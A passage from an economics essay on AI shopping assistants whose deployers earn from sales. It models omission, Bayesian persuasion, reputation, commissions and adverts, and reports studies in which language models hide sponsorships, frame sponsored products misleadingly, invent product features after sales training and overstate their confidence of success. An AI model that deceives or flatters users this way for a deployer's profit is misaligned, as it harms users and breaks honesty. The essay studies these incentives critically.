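Omission can be profitable even when very few users are credulous. Suppose again that a product suits 60% of users, and that the assistant can always tell which ones. It announces good matches and says nothing about mismatches. Skeptical users treat silence as a warning, just as they would treat an honest "this won't suit you", so the deployer loses no sales to them by leaving the warning out. A fraction *c* of users reads nothing into the silence and buys. The deployer therefore earns 0.6 + 0.4*c* per user,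 compared with 0.6 from full honesty, so omission is more profitable whenever *c* is above zero. In the cheap-talk example, telling everybody to buy was more profitable than honesty only when more than 30% of users were credulous.

The role of feedback in the experiment by Jin and colleagues is a bad sign for users of assistants, because occasional buyers get little practice at interpreting what an assistant omits. They may get none with credence goods, such as much financial advice, whose quality they can't judge even after use.

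Having another AI read the advice might not solve the problem. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had five language models bargain as buyers and sellers, sometimes with only one side informed. A language model scored them for honesty and credulity on a scale from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. When only the seller was informed, sellers averaged between 1.04 and 1.25 for honesty, depending on the model, and buyers averaged between 2.25 and 2.58 for credulity. These scores measure trust in general rather than how buyers interpret a seller's silence, but they give little reason to expect an AI buyer to be as skeptical as the buyer in Milgrom's model.

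### Omission should be commoner than lying

These results suggest that an assistant working for a deployer with a stake in the outcome will leave out unfavourable facts, or overplay favourable ones, more often than it states falsehoods. A user can catch a false price at the checkout, and a model trained to be honest may refuse to write one. It is much harder to object to a missing price, especially in a short answer.

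Generous framing shares some of these advantages. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) treats it as a mechanism of deception separate from fabrication and omission, and includes true claims that are framed misleadingly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls literally true statements intended to mislead "paltering". An assistant would be paltering if it praised the power of a motor that it knew tended to burn out.

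The flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues fit the prediction well. The researchers detected no false statements about features such as cost, flight duration or stopovers in any model's answers. Yet many models described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for, and some concealed its price or the sponsorship. The models hid the sponsorship much more often than the price, as one would expect if omissions are safest where users don't notice them. A traveller expects to see a fare but may never think to ask about a commission. However, the models may not have reasoned this way. The experiment was also an easy test of factual honesty, because the researchers supplied the flight details.

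Training for sales could weaken the prediction. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studies language models competing for audiences, compares three sales pitches for the same product. The original model's pitch made no claim about the material. After one kind of training to win over audiences, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", which is vague but hard to call false. After another, it gave the material as silicone, which the product description did not mention. This single example can't show how often such a shift occurs, but it suggests that a model that merely omits facts when prompted to favour a sponsor might start inventing them if its training rewarded sales.

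## Bayesian persuasion: when the deployer fixes a rule in advance

In the running example, an assistant that relies on cheap talk sells nothing, although honest advice would earn the deployer and its users 0.3 each. The deployer would therefore gain if it could commit to a rule for what the assistant will say in each case. Bayesian persuasion models a deployer that can make this commitment. The deployer fixes the rule before it learns anything about a particular user, users know the rule, and the assistant follows it.

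*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the model with a prosecutor and a judge. In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses what to investigate but must report the result truthfully. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

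### The deployer's best rule

The running example has the same numbers, with a purchase in place of a conviction. Suppose the assistant recommends the product to every user it suits and to a share *q* of those it does not suit. After a recommendation, the posterior that the product suits the user is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

Users buy if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7*q* to be no more than 0.3, so *q* can be at most 3/7. The deployer earns 1 from every recommendation that users follow, so it chooses the highest value that still leads them to buy, *q* = 3/7.

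Out of 1,000 users, the assistant recommends the product to the 300 it suits and to 300 of the 700 it doesn't. All 600 buy, and half of them would have been better off not buying. The assistant correctly tells the remaining 400 that the product doesn't suit them. The deployer earns 0.6 per user, twice what it would earn if the assistant were fully honest. The users' gains and losses cancel out, so on average they do no better than if the assistant had said nothing.

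These users are not making a mistake. They know that half of the recommendations are wrong, and an even chance of a good match is just enough to make them buy. If the deployer lowered *q* to 0.4, the posterior would rise to about 0.52, sales would fall to 58%, and users would gain 0.02 on average.

The assistant can follow such a rule without lying or choosing at random if it uses a lax test. Suppose it recommends a laptop to everyone whose software the laptop can run at all. That might include everyone the laptop suits and 3/7 of the others, who would find it too slow. The assistant could truthfully tell each of them that "this meets the minimum requirements for your software".

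The deployer needs a more honest rule when users have more to lose. If a bad purchase cost the user 3 instead of 1, users would buy only at a posterior of 0.75 or more. The deployer could then recommend the product to only 1/7 of the unsuited users, and 40% of all users would buy. Users would still gain nothing on average, because the deployer would again choose a rule that leaves them indifferent between buying and not buying when the product is recommended.

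Commitment also makes outright deception less tempting. With cheap talk, telling everybody to buy was more profitable than honesty once more than 30% of users were credulous. A deployer that can commit to the 3/7 rule earns 0.6 from it, so telling everybody to buy is more profitable only if more than 60% of users are credulous.

### Reading the rule off a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is to search for the best set of posteriors instead of the best wording. Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior. Any set that meets this condition can be produced by some disclosure rule.

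The deployer's earnings depend on the user's posterior, which runs from 0 to 1. Earnings are 0 until the posterior reaches 0.5, where the user starts to buy, and 1 from there on, so their graph is a step. The concave envelope of this graph is the lowest curve that never dips below it and never bends upwards. It follows the path of a string stretched tightly over the step, rising in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the edge of the step, then running flat along the top.

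The most the deployer can earn is the height of the envelope at the prior. Below 0.5 the envelope is twice the posterior, so at the prior of 0.3 it is 0.6. The best rule produces the posteriors at the two ends of the sloping part, 0 and 0.5. These must average 0.3, so 60% of users hear "buy" and have a posterior of 0.5, while the other 40% hear "don't buy" and have a posterior of 0.

The graph also shows when persuasion can't help the deployer. At a prior of 0.6, as in the example of an assistant that might not know the answer, the envelope and the original line are both at 1. Users already buy without advice, so the deployer's best rule is to tell them nothing about the match.

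Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication with a rational receiver can give the sender a better result than this. In the running example, 0.6 is therefore the most that any deployer with rational users can achieve, whether or not it can commit to a rule in advance.

### Can a deployer commit?

AI assistants fit the Bayesian persuasion model well in some respects. The deployer chooses one trained model and one system prompt for millions of conversations before it knows who the users will be. The same choices then apply to every user, and the deployer doesn't decide separately whether to mislead each one. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the similar example of a school that adopts a coarse grading policy.

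A school's pupils and their future employers can find out its grading policy. Lin and colleagues divide commitment into three steps: the sender chooses a rule, tells the receiver what it is, and then follows it. A deployer certainly chooses a rule, but users ordinarily see only the recommendation. Even the full system prompt would not show them what behavior the model learned in training or which products the search left out.

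A fixed rule that users cannot see is no more credible than cheap talk. Suppose users expect the 3/7 rule. If the deployer secretly tells the assistant to recommend the product to everyone, the deployer sells to all 1,000 users instead of 600, because "buy" looks the same under either rule. Users who foresee this won't buy at all. Commitment requires that users' beliefs change when the deployer changes the rule, and applying one rule consistently across a million conversations doesn't ensure that.

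The deployer must also keep to the rule. It can rewrite a system prompt overnight, so a published prompt shows users only what it was on that day. In the cases where Kamenica and Gentzkow find commitment plausible, something prevents a quiet change. American law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers who want to publish in a major journal must register a trial before enrolling anyone. A deployer might get a similar effect from outside audits, or from a public record of its past accuracy, which *Persuasion for the long run* studies as a substitute for commitment.

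An assistant could announce its rule in the conversation, as the persuading model does in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) when it explains how its message depends on the facts. This makes Bayesian persuasion usable in ordinary dialogue, but the explanation is itself cheap talk unless something holds the model to it. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues had language models play both sides in settings such as recommendation letters and courtrooms, and reproduced the classic results. To do so, they stated the commitment assumption to the models, which nobody does for a real user.

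Training an assistant to persuade doesn't create commitment either. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, whenever it moved another model's stated opinion in the desired direction. The trained model became much more persuasive, including against models it had not trained with. But the receiver stayed fixed during training and never learned the sender's rule. This training gives the sender no incentive to stop at 3/7, because lying more often does not make the receiver less likely to believe it.

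A sender can commit to something other than what it says. According to *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), a sender that can bind itself to make payments, but not to a disclosure rule, can reach the same best payoffs as in suitable versions of Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a sender that chooses a test before knowing its result, and can then hide the result but not falsify it. This sender can sometimes do as well as one with full commitment, provided that hiding the result leads to the outcome it likes least. The running example meets that condition, since users who hear nothing don't buy. A compatibility check that users could run themselves might therefore be more credible than any promise about the assistant's advice.

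### When users only partly believe the rule

Real deployers probably fall somewhere between full commitment and none. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model this with a probability, here called *x*, that the message follows the rule the sender announced. Otherwise, the sender sees the facts and sends whatever message it likes. The receiver knows *x* but can't tell whether the message followed the rule.

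In the running example, an assistant free to ignore the rule always says "buy". Let the announced rule recommend the product to every suited user and to a share *q* of the unsuited ones. An unsuited user then hears "buy" with probability

*xq* + (1 − *x*)

As before, users buy only if this is at most 3/7. Rearranging gives

*q* ≤ 1 − 4/(7*x*)

Since *q* can't be negative, *x* must be at least 4/7, or about 57%. Below that, even a completely honest rule can't persuade users to buy. With *x* = 0.5, for example, half of the unsuited users hear "buy", so the posterior after a recommendation is 0.3 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.46, and nobody buys. A special phrase reserved for sincere recommendations wouldn't help, because the assistant would use it whenever it was free to ignore the rule.

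| Probability *x* that the rule holds | Share of unsuited users the announced rule tells to buy | Users who buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 60% |
| 4/7 | 0 | 60% |
| Below 4/7 | No rule works | 0% |

Sales therefore jump from nothing to 60% when *x* reaches 4/7. Above that point, the deployer announces a stricter rule that exactly offsets users' doubts, so sales stay at 60%. A deployer whose rule already holds 60% of the time gains no sales by becoming more reliable. Users gain nothing on average at any value of *x*.

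Lipnowski and colleagues show that such collapses are common but rarely occur right at full credibility, and that a receiver can sometimes benefit from a less credible sender. In their example, a country's leader uses a central bank report to encourage a firm to invest. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can make a large investment, a small one or none. At full credibility, the leader's best report is right three times in four, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as without a report. When *x* is 2/3, the leader has to order a fully honest report to be believed at all, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

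The firm gains because the fully credible report left out some bad news. After an unfavourable report, the economy still had a one in four chance of being good, and the firm still made a small investment. The running example has no such bad news left to reveal, because a user who hears "don't buy" already knows for certain that the product is unsuitable. A user choosing between a premium laptop, a basic one and none is closer to the firm's position, so some distrust of the assistant might improve its advice.

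This analysis assumes that users know *x*. Suppose they believe it is 0.8, and the deployer announces the rule that matches that belief, but *x* is really 0.5. About 64% of unsuited users then hear "buy". Sales rise to 75%, and users lose 0.15 on average. The deployer therefore profits when users think it is more reliable than it is.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested partial commitment in a laboratory experiment. Senders first chose a public rule, then learned the facts and could privately revise it, and chance decided which version produced the message. More commitment made communication more informative when messages could not be checked, and less informative when senders could withhold facts but not misstate them. The theory predicts both results.

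In the running example, if the assistant can prove a good match but the deployer has not committed to a rule, the assistant proves every good match, users treat silence as a warning, and the deployer and users each gain 0.3. A deployer that can commit does better by having the assistant warn only 4/7 of the unsuited users and stay silent with everyone else. Users who get no warning then have an even chance of a good match, so 60% of all users buy and their average gain falls to zero. When users can check the facts, commitment may therefore help the deployer and hurt users.

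The senders in the experiment did not fully exploit this. With full commitment, they should have revealed the same amount whether or not messages could be checked, but they revealed more when messages could be checked. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as though they could not commit. A company that tests many versions of a system prompt might be better at finding the profitable rule.

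### When users can check for themselves

A user who doubts a recommendation can read reviews or ask a second assistant, though this takes time. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) adds this option. A platform recommends either a safe product or a risky one, and earns more when the consumer takes the risky one. Only the platform knows the risky product's value to the consumer, which may be negative. When the platform recommends the risky product, the consumer can accept, refuse, or pay to learn its exact value. The cost of checking varies across consumers.

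If the platform can commit to a rule in advance, its best policy is to recommend every product whose value to the consumer is above a cut-off somewhat below zero. This includes all the good products and the less harmful of the bad ones. Consumers who check a recommendation buy only if the product is good, while the rest buy whatever is recommended. Recommending more bad products therefore increases sales to people who don't check, but it also prompts more people to check. The platform weighs these effects much as a monopolist weighs a higher price against lost customers.

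Making checking easier makes the platform more honest when few consumers find checking unusually hard, but Gao and Ma found that it can do the opposite when the population mixes careful and careless consumers. In one of their numerical examples, half of all risky products are bad. Checking takes little effort for 70% of consumers and on average 20 times as much for the rest. As the effort falls by the same proportion for everyone, the platform eventually stops trying to keep the careful consumers' trust, because they will check no matter what it does, and exploits the others. At that point, the share of bad products that it recommends jumps from about 39% to 92%, and consumer welfare falls by 6% even though checking takes less effort.

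This reversal can't happen without commitment. A platform that hasn't committed to a rule looks at each product first and recommends a bad one whenever that earns more than recommending the safe one. If the safe product earns it a quarter as much as the risky one, it keeps adding bad recommendations until only a quarter of consumers accept without checking, or until it runs out of bad products. If it stops at a quarter, it earns no more than it would by being honest. When checking becomes easier, it takes fewer false recommendations to reduce unchecked acceptance to a quarter, so false recommendations never rise and consumers are never worse off.

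Even so, Gao and Ma prove that consumers do at least as well when the platform can commit, and usually better. This holds when the safe product earns the platform something and the risky product is worth taking on average. A platform that commits considers the trust it would lose with each extra false recommendation, while one that decides case by case ignores this loss and recommends more bad products than is good even for itself. But commitment also makes the effect of a policy such as publishing standardised product data harder to predict. Gao and Ma's result depends on consumers knowing the platform's rule, which users of an assistant generally don't.

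### Testing the threshold on live buyers

The 3/7 limit is one case of a general threshold. If a product is good with probability *p*, is worth *v* when good and nothing when bad, and costs *c*, the largest share of bad products that a seller can recommend before a rational buyer stops listening is

*q\** = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*v*/*c* − 1), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

With *p* = 0.3, *v* = 2 and *c* = 1, the formula gives 3/7. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) tested the threshold in the GLEE competition, where software agents play economic games in natural language against a pool of other agents and people. A seller-buyer game lasts 20 rounds. In each round, the seller learns whether its product is good and sends a message, and the buyer then decides whether to buy at a fixed price.

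Galat and Rizoiu's sellers followed fixed programs. They recommended every good product and, depending on a random assignment, 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the bad ones. The experiment covered 7,391 games, and the researchers committed to their analysis before looking at any of the sellers' results.

In some games the threshold was 1, so a buyer would at least break even by buying blind. In those games, recommending everything raised sales from 61% of rounds to 81%, about half the increase that the theory predicts. In games with a threshold below 1, like the running example, recommending everything lowered sales by about 7 percentage points compared with honesty. The theory also predicts a drop, but a larger one, because rational buyers who knew the seller's rule would have stopped buying altogether.

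These buyers had to work out the rule from experience. When sellers recommended everything, buyers bought 78% of the time in the first round but only 46% by the sixth, the same rate as for honest sellers. The experiment is therefore a better test of how people and programs learn about a seller than of commitment. Someone who asks an assistant about one laptop has no earlier rounds to learn from. The results combine human and software buyers, so they don't show whether language models are easier to mislead than people.

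Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered the same competition with a seller that used the same formula. When buying blind was unprofitable and buyers knew what a good product was worth, the seller kept a safe margin below the threshold at first, then dropped that margin near the end, when buyers had little time left to punish it. A deployer that can change its system prompt has the same opportunity.

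### Who writes the rule

In the running example, users follow the assistant's advice if they believe the deployer's rule and it recommends the product to at most 3/7 of unsuited users. If *q* is the share of unsuited users who are recommended the product, the deployer earns 0.3 + 0.7*q* and users gain 0.3 − 0.7*q*. The total is always 0.6, so the choice of rule affects only how it is split.

| Rule | Share of unsuited users told to buy | Deployer's gain | Users' gain |
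|---|---|---|---|
| None that users believe | Any | 0 | 0 |
| Best for users | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A compromise | 3/14 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Best for the deployer | 3/7 | 0.6 | 0 |

A deployer that skeptical users don't believe should therefore welcome an honest rule enforced by somebody else, since it would earn 0.3 instead of nothing. A deployer that can already make its own rule believable has good reason to resist, because it would lose half its earnings. So does one with so many credulous customers that telling everybody to buy earns more than honesty.

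Verifying that an assistant follows its published rule also doesn't establish that its advice helps users. A deployer could publish the 3/7 rule, follow it exactly and pass every inspection, and its users would on average be no better off than if they had never asked.

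## What restrains the deployer: reputation, rivals and subscriptions

In the models so far, bad advice costs the deployer only the sales it loses to skeptical users. A real deployer also risks future income, because its users come back with new questions, can open a rival's assistant in seconds, and often pay a monthly fee that they can cancel. A deployer that expects most of its income from future conversations would be foolish to risk it for one commission on a blender. These three pressures could keep assistants fairly honest and leave regulators little to add, but only if users find out about bad advice, and often they don't.

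### How much repeat business honesty requires

Joel Sobel showed in 1985 that an adviser who deals with the same person repeatedly may communicate more honestly to build credibility, as *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) notes. The running example gives a rough idea of how much repeat business this takes.

Suppose the same user returns repeatedly, each time asking about a new product that has a 0.3 chance of suiting them. The user follows the assistant's recommendations until they discover a false one, and then never follows one again. Let *d* be the chance that the user discovers a false recommendation, and let δ (delta) be the weight the deployer gives to the next question relative to the present one. This weight is below 1 because the user may not return and later income is worth less.

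An honest assistant earns 0.3 per question on average, so all future questions together are worth δ × 0.3/(1 − δ) today. Selling to an unsuited user earns 1 now and destroys that future income with probability *d*. Honesty is therefore the more profitable choice if

*d* × δ × 0.3/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

| Chance of discovery *d* | Lowest δ that keeps the assistant honest | Further questions the deployer must expect |
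|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 333 |

The last column assumes that δ reflects only the chance that the user returns. Someone who asks for shopping advice every week easily meets the conditions in the first two rows, while someone who buys a laptop every few years may not. But the laptop buyer may also use the assistant for work, and might stop using it altogether after catching it in a lie. The deployer would then lose much more than the commissions.

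Discipline is weakest for credence goods. A user whose assistant recommends an expensive pension fund may never learn that a cheaper one would have done better, so *d* is close to zero and almost no amount of repeat business is enough to keep the deployer honest. Omissions are also harder to discover than false statements, and some users may not notice steering. Reputation therefore does most to prevent outright lies about things users can soon check, and a self-interested assistant already has other reasons to avoid those lies.

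### Public records and what they miss

A user's discovery of a lie does the deployer more damage if other people hear about it, which could happen through reviews and ratings. If each discovery drove away ten users instead of one, a 10% chance of discovery would deter lying as much as certain discovery does in the table.

*Persuasion for the long run*, by James Best and Daniel Quigley, studies a seller who faces a new customer each time. Each buyer leaves a public review that matches the product's true quality with probability *p*. After a bad review, later customers ignore the seller for a while. To deter a lie that earns 1, this punishment must cost the seller 1/*p*, because a bad product gets a bad review only with probability *p*. But good products sometimes get bad reviews too, so an honest seller also suffers the punishment, at an average cost of (1 − *p*)/*p* for each good product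 it sells. With the running example's prior, a patient and honest deployer would earn

0.3 × [1 − (1 − *p*)/*p*] = 0.3 × (2*p* − 1)/*p*

This is 0.3 if reviews are always right, 0.2 if they are right three-quarters of the time, and zero if they are no better than a coin toss.

A fully public record can't make the 3/7 rule from Bayesian persuasion profitable. That rule requires an assistant to mix lies with honest warnings, which it will do only if both earn the same. The punishment for lying must therefore cancel out everything the lies earn. This means the deployer can do no better than full honesty, which is also the best rule for users.

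Summary ratings can produce a different result. Best and Quigley describe a "review aggregator" that shows customers only whether a seller's current rating is good or bad. The seller keeps a good rating for a long series of sales, then the aggregator counts the bad reviews. If there are too many, the rating turns bad for a fixed period. Customers don't know when the next count is due. Over a long series, the mistakes in individual reviews average out, so a seller who behaves as required almost never fails. But the limit on bad reviews can be set to allow some lies. A strict limit can keep the deployer almost fully honest, while a lenient one can let it earn almost as much as under the 3/7 rule, leaving users with almost nothing.

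Some evidence from finance suggests that publishing aggregate records changes advice. In 2002 the National Association of Securities Dealers, which regulated American brokers, made firms publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. Best and Quigley cite studies that found "buy" recommendations fell from 60% of the total to 42%, and that share prices then responded more strongly to them. The equivalent for an assistant might be the share of laptop conversations in which it recommends a sponsor's laptop.

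A record is less useful if most lies never enter it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a public score that rises when a seller admits that a product is poor, falls when somebody detects a false claim, and otherwise stays the same. If the seller misdescribes a share *u* of its poor products, and a fraction γ (gamma) of these false claims come to light, the score settles at

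(1 − *u*)/(1 − *u* + γ*u*)

In the main example, 30% of products are good, the detection rate γ is 0.3, and the typical buyer needs at least even odds of a good product. A seller who lies about half of its poor products has a score of 0.77, although its true rate of honesty is 0.5. If buyers take the score at face value, this is the seller's best policy, giving the seller an average of 0.4225 sales per customer. If buyers knew the detection rate and allowed for it, the seller would average 0.3, the same as from complete honesty. People who use an AI assistant have no obvious way to learn the detection rate.

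Arcaklioglu and Eksin also examined whether a seller should build up a good score and then exploit it. When the score adjusts slowly, this earns no more than holding the score at its most profitable level, although such cycles can earn more when demand is seasonal. A steady, moderately dishonest policy may therefore be a greater concern than a sudden betrayal, and it involves no change in behaviour that anyone could notice.

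### Rival assistants

Competition makes a bad reputation more costly, because a user who discovers a false recommendation can switch to a rival. But it can also weaken the incentive to be honest. If users often switch for unrelated reasons, such as a rival's new features, the deployer has less future income to protect. For example, if one user in five leaves after each question whatever the assistant says, δ is at most 0.8, and the left side of the honesty condition is only 0.6 even with a 50% chance of discovery.

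Users also have to be able to tell which assistant gives better advice. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models this with a personal software agent that asks several platforms for recommendations and picks one for the user. Platforms can exaggerate how well their products match the request, and the user learns the true value of only the chosen product. If the agent believes every claim, there is an equilibrium in which all the platforms claim a perfect match. The agent can't tell the claims apart, so it picks at random and the user gets a product of average value instead of the best one.

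The agent can do better by recording how much each platform exaggerated and subtracting that from its next claim. This takes time, because each purchase tests only one platform. Suppose a user's original platform always offers a value of 0.5, and nine others join the market. One of them offers 1, the other eight offer 0, and all ten platforms claim 1. Over the first five purchases, the user gets at most 0.3 on average, less than the 0.5 they would have got from their original platform. Zheng and colleagues show that the number of purchases needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms, and that the guarantee also requires each platform's exaggeration to stay fairly steady. In their simulation based on Amazon data, keeping records helped, but users still did worse on average than with their original platform.

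Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar market in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, with language models in all the roles. They built shopping requests from real Amazon histories and checked whether the comparison included an item that the actual customer had bought and rated highly. It did in nearly 90% of cases when the agent asked all the competing platforms, compared with about 20% when the user had to choose a platform first.

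The agent also favored platforms that exaggerated. Hong and colleagues gave equal numbers of platforms three styles of presentation, one of which was confident, selectively positive and liable to play down limitations without inventing product features. Platforms using this style took 73–78% of the top positions in the agent's rankings. When the agent kept records of whether each platform's past claims had proved true, that share fell to 36–41%, close to the one-third expected under equal treatment, and the user bought the highly rated item more often. These results come from simulated buyers and an agent that works only for the user. An assistant that earns commissions from the platforms would have less reason to keep such records.

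### Rival sponsors

Deployers compete for users, but sponsors also compete for the assistant's recommendation. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model this kind of competition in markets such as financial products and health care, where customers rely on an intermediary's advice. Two sellers, A and B, each offer the adviser a commission. The adviser has private information about which product suits the customer and also cares to some extent about getting it right, because of fines, reputation or conscience. If *w* is the value the adviser places on a suitable sale over an unsuitable one, it recommends A when the probability that A is the better match is at least

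½ − (commission on A − commission on B)/(2*w*)

Suppose A pays 1.5 and B pays 1. If *w* is 5, the adviser recommends A whenever the probability that A is better is at least 0.45, so the bias is slight. If *w* is 1, the cut-off falls to 0.25, so the adviser may recommend A even when B is three times as likely to be the better match.

If both sellers pay the same, the cut-off is one-half however large the payments are. Inderst and Ottaviani show that sellers do pay the same when their products cost the same to supply, because both have the same reason to pay. A less scrupulous adviser then attracts higher commissions but gives the same advice, which is the strongest argument for letting sponsors compete.

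If A costs less to supply, its seller has a larger margin and pays the adviser more, so advice tilts towards A. Some tilt raises the total gains from trade, because the lower supply cost can outweigh a slightly worse fit for the customer. But customers don't share in those gains, because sellers in the model charge as much as the recommended product is worth to customers on average. "Efficient" advice in this sense is therefore a weaker standard than advice that serves the user.

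Policies that reduce commissions have mixed effects by the same standard. Disclosure lowers both suppliers' commissions, but the cheaper supplier's falls more. Disclosure therefore improves efficiency when the adviser cares little about suitability, but can reduce efficiency when the adviser cares a lot. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* accordingly reports that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter. A cap on commissions has no effect on advice if the suppliers are alike, and otherwise moves the adviser's cut-off back towards one-half.

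The main model assumes that the customer always buys one of the two products. In the running example, 70% of users should buy nothing, and no sponsor pays an assistant to tell them that. Equal commissions would make the assistant impartial between two blenders, but it would still have an incentive to sell one of them. Inderst and Ottaviani report that their main results survive when the adviser sometimes recommends against buying, but sellers then behave like local monopolists. Each pays to turn a "don't buy" into a sale, and no rival commission counteracts that payment.

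Competition for users therefore helps users when they can detect bad advice and switch to a rival, but competition for commissions hurts them when one sponsor can outbid the others. It also hurts them when their best option is a product that pays no commission, or buying nothing.

### Adverts, subscriptions and limits on advertising

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides, for each question from a non-paying user, whether to include an advert in the answer. In the model, an advert earns money immediately if the user engages with the answer, but repeated adverts make users more likely to leave for good. Advert-free answers make them more likely to stay and eventually subscribe.

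The company does best by showing an advert only if the expected revenue is at least as large as the future income it puts at risk. If an advert earns 5 cents from each user who engages, and 60% of users engage, it brings in an average of 3 cents per user. The company should then show it only if doing so costs no more than 3 cents in future advertising and subscription income. Under this policy, users who dislike adverts more see fewer of them, and questions that attract high advertising revenue carry more. Those are presumably often questions about what to buy, where biased advice does the most direct harm.

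Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 users over 20 periods and found that showing adverts every time brought in more money early on but left the company with fewer users and subscribers. They also find that stronger rivals push a company towards advert-free answers, but this depends on the assumption that competition increases the long-run advantage of such answers. Competition could instead reduce that advantage. If users will probably leave soon, a company has less reason to invest in them and might prefer to show them adverts while it can.

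The penalty for advertising in this model comes from users' reactions to adverts. A labelled advert may annoy users, but they won't leave over a recommendation that quietly favours a sponsor until they suspect it. Their dislike of adverts could therefore make hidden steering more attractive to the deployer.

Ji and colleagues consider a company with no rivals, which chooses the quality, advertising and price of each of its plans. Users differ in how much they value quality. Adverts reduce the useful quality of a plan, for instance by steering a recommendation or weakening trust in it. But their revenue also funds better service, which in turn makes the adverts more valuable. As a result, some people who would get no useful service from a subscription-only company do get it when adverts help fund it.

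Adverts can harm even subscribers who never see them. When the company puts adverts in its middle plans and lowers the quality of those plans, premium subscribers have less reason to switch to a cheaper plan. The company can then charge them more for the same advert-free service. In the model, every advert-free subscriber is worse off than they would be with a subscription-only company.

A limit on advertising therefore has effects throughout the range of plans. In one example, adverts at the maximum intensity destroy 90% of a plan's useful quality. Consumer surplus, the value users get minus what they pay, is as follows once the company has adjusted its quality and prices:

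| Rule | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| No limit on adverts | 0.032 |
| Cap at 78% of maximum intensity | 0.049 |
| Complete ban | 0.042 |

The cap leaves heavily advertised plans with about 30% of their quality instead of 10%. This makes them better alternatives to the premium plan, so the company has to offer premium subscribers a better deal too. A ban goes further but removes the revenue that pays for service to people who would spend little on it.

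The ranking depends on the numbers chosen. If some users would get no useful service even with unlimited adverts, a very loose cap leaves consumers worse off overall than no cap. The example shows that a moderate cap can be better than either extreme, but to set one, regulators would need to know how much harm adverts do and how much service they fund.

### What subscriptions leave in place

A flat fee gives a company no stake in which laptop a subscriber buys. If the company also earns commissions, the fee strengthens its incentive to be honest because it has more to lose. Suppose users discover 10% of false recommendations, δ is 0.9, and a user who discovers one also cancels their subscription. With commissions alone, the left side of the honesty condition is 0.27, well below the required 1. It reaches 1 if subscriptions add a profit of about 0.81 of a commission per question.

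Other conflicts remain. A shop can charge for membership and still earn more when its assistant recommends the shop's own brand. Any deployer with several plans also gains from upselling. If a user asks whether the free plan is good enough for them, the assistant is advising on its own deployer's product, so the user has no more reason to trust a "no" than any other seller's recommendation.

Subscriptions also reward a deployer for pleasing its users. People renew if they feel well served, but that feeling is a poor guide to the quality of advice they can't judge. If subscribers prefer flattering models, an assistant that tells them their business plan is sound may keep more of them than one that points out the flaws.

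Charging for each task creates a more direct conflict. In the model by Arghal and colleagues, a user can do a task themselves or pay an AI agent to try it. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. The user sees the result only after paying, and doesn't know how honest or able the agent is. If users expected honest reports, they would blame bad luck when an agent reported high confidence and then failed. An agent that expected to fail could then claim high confidence without hurting its reputation for honesty, so honest reporting can't be an equilibrium.

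Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that reports like these would eliminate 68% of what the user and agent could gain from delegating tasks. Of that loss, 71% arises because the reports no longer contain the information the user needs, so even a user who fully understood the exaggeration could not recover that part of the loss.

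## How assistants behave when a sponsor pays

The economic models predict what an assistant would say if it pursued its deployer's profit, but not whether a language model trained to be helpful will do this when its deployer asks. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues published experiments that tested this in 23 language models from seven families.

### Seven conflicts of interest

Wu and colleagues worked out how a sponsored assistant could break each of Grice's rules, which also require a speaker to be relevant, brief and clear. They also drew on American advertising law, under which a ranking that looks objective but depends on payment can count as deceptive. They arrived at seven situations:

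| Situation | Better for the user | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Two products are equal, but the sponsored one costs more | Recommend the cheaper one | Recommend the sponsored one |
| The user asks to buy from an unsponsored seller | Make the purchase | Bring up a sponsored alternative |
| The user is choosing between a sponsored and an unsponsored product | Describe both honestly | Lie about or flatter the sponsored one |
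| The assistant recommends a sponsored product | Mention the sponsorship | Leave it out |
| The sponsored product has a flaw | Mention the flaw | Leave it out |
| The assistant can do a task that a sponsor also sells | Do the task | Send the user to the sponsor |
| A sponsor's service is relevant but probably harmful | Help without it | Recommend it |

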